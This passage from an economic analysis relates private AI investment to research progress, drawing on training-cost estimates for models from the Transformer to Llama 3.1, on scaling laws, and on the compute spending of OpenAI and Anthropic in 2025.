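For small changes, the effect is roughly the share times the exponent, so halving either halves the effect. Nobody has measured λ for AI well enough to say which column is right.

The 20 percent share matches McKinsey's estimate for 2016, but that estimate covers all AI spending, not just research. If start-ups spend a quarter of their money on research and everyone else spends half, start-ups supply only 11 percent of research input. Doubling their funding would then speed up progress by about 5 percent.

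Higher prices would reduce the effect further. Few people could do advanced AI research in 2017, so some of the new money must have gone into higher pay for the same people. If a 20 percent rise in spending pushes up the price of research by 10 percent, it buys only 9 percent more research. But large companies may spend more when start-ups threaten them. If they had raised their spending by 10 percent in response, total input would have grown by 28 percent instead of 20.

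The model also helps explain why year-by-year comparisons of funding and progress showed so little. Private investment in AI was 2.5 times as high in 2018 as in 2016. If private investment made up 20 percent of total input at the start and the exponent was 0.5, that increase would have raised total input by 30 percent and the pace of progress by about 14 percent. The yearly cut in the winning ImageNet error rate varied between 16 and 47 percent from 2012 to 2017, so a 14 percent change in the underlying pace would have been almost impossible to see.

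### Why steady progress may need rising spending

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that research effort has risen substantially in many industries while productivity has fallen sharply. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a doubling about every two years, each one needed about 15 percent more researchers than the one before.

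Bloom and colleagues describe a fall in *A*, which happens when a field uses up its easier ideas, so the same budget produces less progress each year. With a low exponent λ, by contrast, extra money has less effect in any given year because more people are working on the same problems at once.

If AI research resembles chip research, spending has to keep growing to maintain the pace of progress. With λ at 0.5 and *A* falling by 10 percent a year, research input would need to grow by about 23 percent a year. A rising investment total therefore doesn't by itself show that research is speeding up, because investment could rise just as quickly if progress were steady and becoming more expensive.

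AI may have been an exception between 2012 and 2018. Deep learning had only recently started to work well, and a result like AlexNet can raise *A* by making many other problems easier. That would fit the large gains small teams made in those years. It would also mean progress could accelerate for reasons that had little to do with funding.

The finding also depends on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues use percentages, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 components on a chip counts the same as going from one billion to two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find on this measure, but questions whether it should be the benchmark. The choice of unit can matter just as much in AI. The ImageNet winners cut the error rate by 9.4 percentage points in 2012 and 3.1 points in 2015, which looks like a slowdown, but in percentage terms the 2015 cut was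 larger, at 47 percent compared with 36 percent in 2012.

### What the landmark models cost to train

Training costs indicate more directly how much money a research result needed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* estimates what it would have cost to rent the chips used to train some well-known models. The table below adds a figure for BERT from Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* and two estimates for AlphaGo Zero. The last column compares each cost with private investment in AI that year.

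| Model | Year | Cost of final training run | Cost per $1 million of private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $670 | $0.03 |
| AlphaGo Zero, from hardware prices | 2017 | $1.5 million | $58 |
| AlphaGo Zero, at rental prices | 2017 | $35 million | $1,375 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | $3,288 | $0.08 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,000 | $2.75 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million | $54 |
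| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million | $757 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | $170 million | $1,122 |

The two most influential language models of 2017 and 2018 cost less to train than a used car. The transformer's training cost is estimated at $670, or $930 according to Voronoi, but the difference is negligible compared with $25.7 billion of private investment.

AlphaGo Zero was far more expensive, though estimates of its cost differ by a factor of more than 20. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the lower figure, spreading the purchase price of the chips over two years of use. The higher figure is from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which uses the number of practice games and the computer's thinking time per move, both published by DeepMind, to calculate that a three-day experiment needed 6,380 of Google's chips. These would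 have cost about $3 million at the public rental price of $6.50 an hour. Scaling this to DeepMind's 40-day experiment gives $35 million.

Rental prices include the cloud company's profit, so Google probably paid much less than $35 million. Even $35 million would have been under a tenth of DeepMind's expenses in 2017.

The cost of a final training run leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. For the transformer, that still comes to less than $3,000. But if its eight authors each spent half a year on the project at $330,000 a year, their time cost about $1.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as much as the final run.

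Money was therefore not the main limit on language research in 2017. Tarn's $2 million computing budget could have paid for the transformer's final run almost 3,000 times. Tarn lacked people who knew what to try and an employer willing to let them spend months on it.

### Scaling laws and the rising cost of the best models

From 2020, researchers had a much better idea of what extra computing power would buy. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training a model and how well the model performs. For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, if the model and its training data are large enough, the loss follows a simple curve:

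*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*a*

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, *C*₀ is a constant, and *a* is about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

These are steep diminishing returns, but they are predictable. Before 2020, a laboratory asking for ten times its budget could promise little more than interesting research. With a scaling law, a laboratory could train several small models, plot their losses, and tell investors roughly what loss to expect from a much larger one. But the curve does not show which new tasks the larger model will be able to do. Epoch AI warns that doubling the amount of computation has not always brought the same improvement in capabilities, and that the gains vary widely between fields.

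Research results came to depend on money more slowly than these dates suggest. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero's training run remained the most expensive for about four years, until Microsoft and Nvidia trained the language model Megatron-Turing NLG. Private investment in AI grew more than fivefold between 2017 and 2021, so most of the new money must have gone to things other than training runs.

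Training costs then rose quickly. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that costs for large models grew about 1.6-fold a year. The data for that estimate began with the unusually expensive AlphaGo systems and ended in mid-2022, before GPT-4, which probably explains much of the difference.

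Staff costs grew along with hardware costs. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware cost of the whole development process rose from $4 million to $90 million, and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284. Across the four models Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 64 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. These shares are rough, because the number of contributors to a paper doesn't show how many hours each person worked.

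Even these figures understate how much money a laboratory needs at the start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, about half the rental estimate in the table. For the chips, this counts only the value they lost during training, since their owner could use them again afterwards. Buying them would have cost about $800 million. A company with little revenue needs investors to pay that, or a cloud provider that will buy the chips and rent them out. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the research by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), calls investment "a key potential bottleneck" for further scaling.

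### The leading laboratories in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some of the companies raising the most money were also training the leading models. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September. Stanford HAI reports that the category covering AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion of private investment that year, 42 percent of the total and far more than any other category.

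Computing power is now one of the main expenses for these companies, although only part of it goes to research. The figures below are Epoch AI estimates, in billions of dollars, from the AI Index's 2026 edition.

| Computing costs, 2025 | Research and development | Running models for users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Anthropic | 4.1 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

In 2024 the totals were $5.8 billion for OpenAI and $2.5 billion for Anthropic. Funding is therefore much more closely connected to research at these two companies than it was at most start-ups in 2018. But together they spent $12.4 billion on research computing, only 3.6 percent of the $344.7 billion of private investment in AI.

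In the simple model, funding for investor-backed companies matters more when they supply a larger share of research input. If they now supply half, doubling their funding would speed up progress by about 22 percent, compared with 10 percent at the old share. Their share may be less than half, because Google and Alibaba, which Stanford HAI ranks second and third for notable models in 2025, can pay for research from their own revenue.

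OpenAI and Anthropic may also be moving toward funding their research from revenue. By early 2026, annualized revenue was about $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 billion at Anthropic, in each case more than the company had spent on computing in 2025. If revenue ends up covering most of their research, deal databases will not include that spending, just as they did not include Google's spending on the transformer.

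A single funding round can still cover more than a year of a company's computing. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion, which was nearly twice what it spent on computing that year and about half of all private investment in AI in 2017.

### Progress that doesn't follow spending

Better methods and cheaper chips have also driven much of AI's progress, and neither necessarily comes from investment in AI companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reportedly trained its V3 model in 2024 for about $6 million, less than a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B. Critics objected that this figure left out salaries, equipment and earlier research, but the Llama estimate leaves out most of those costs too. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers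 achieved this by cleaning and selecting the training data more carefully.

The number of notable models has not risen with investment either. Epoch AI's list has 119 from 2023 and 95 from 2025, while private investment more than tripled. This suggests that companies are spending more on each model. It doesn't show that research slowed, because the list counts minor and major models equally and Epoch AI keeps adding older ones.

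A second equation separates spending from efficiency:

effective compute = dollars spent × calculations per dollar × efficiency of the method

Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. According to Stanford HAI, the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls by 30 percent a year, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as many calculations as the year before. Suppose better methods also double the value of each calculation every year. Effective compute, the product of these three factors, would then grow almost sevenfold a year, and spending would account for slightly less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still nearly triple each year.

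Efficiency depends partly on money, though, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. OpenAI spent many times more than that, $8.3 billion, on research computing in 2025, so most of the money probably went to experiments and other models. Some of those experiments must have been searches for more efficient methods.

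The objection is strongest for 2012 to 2018, when a few people could develop and test an idea like the transformer on a small budget. It is weaker now, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing them at full size is expensive. Efficiency gains also lower the price of existing abilities more than they replace spending on new ones. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while the cost of training the best models kept rising.
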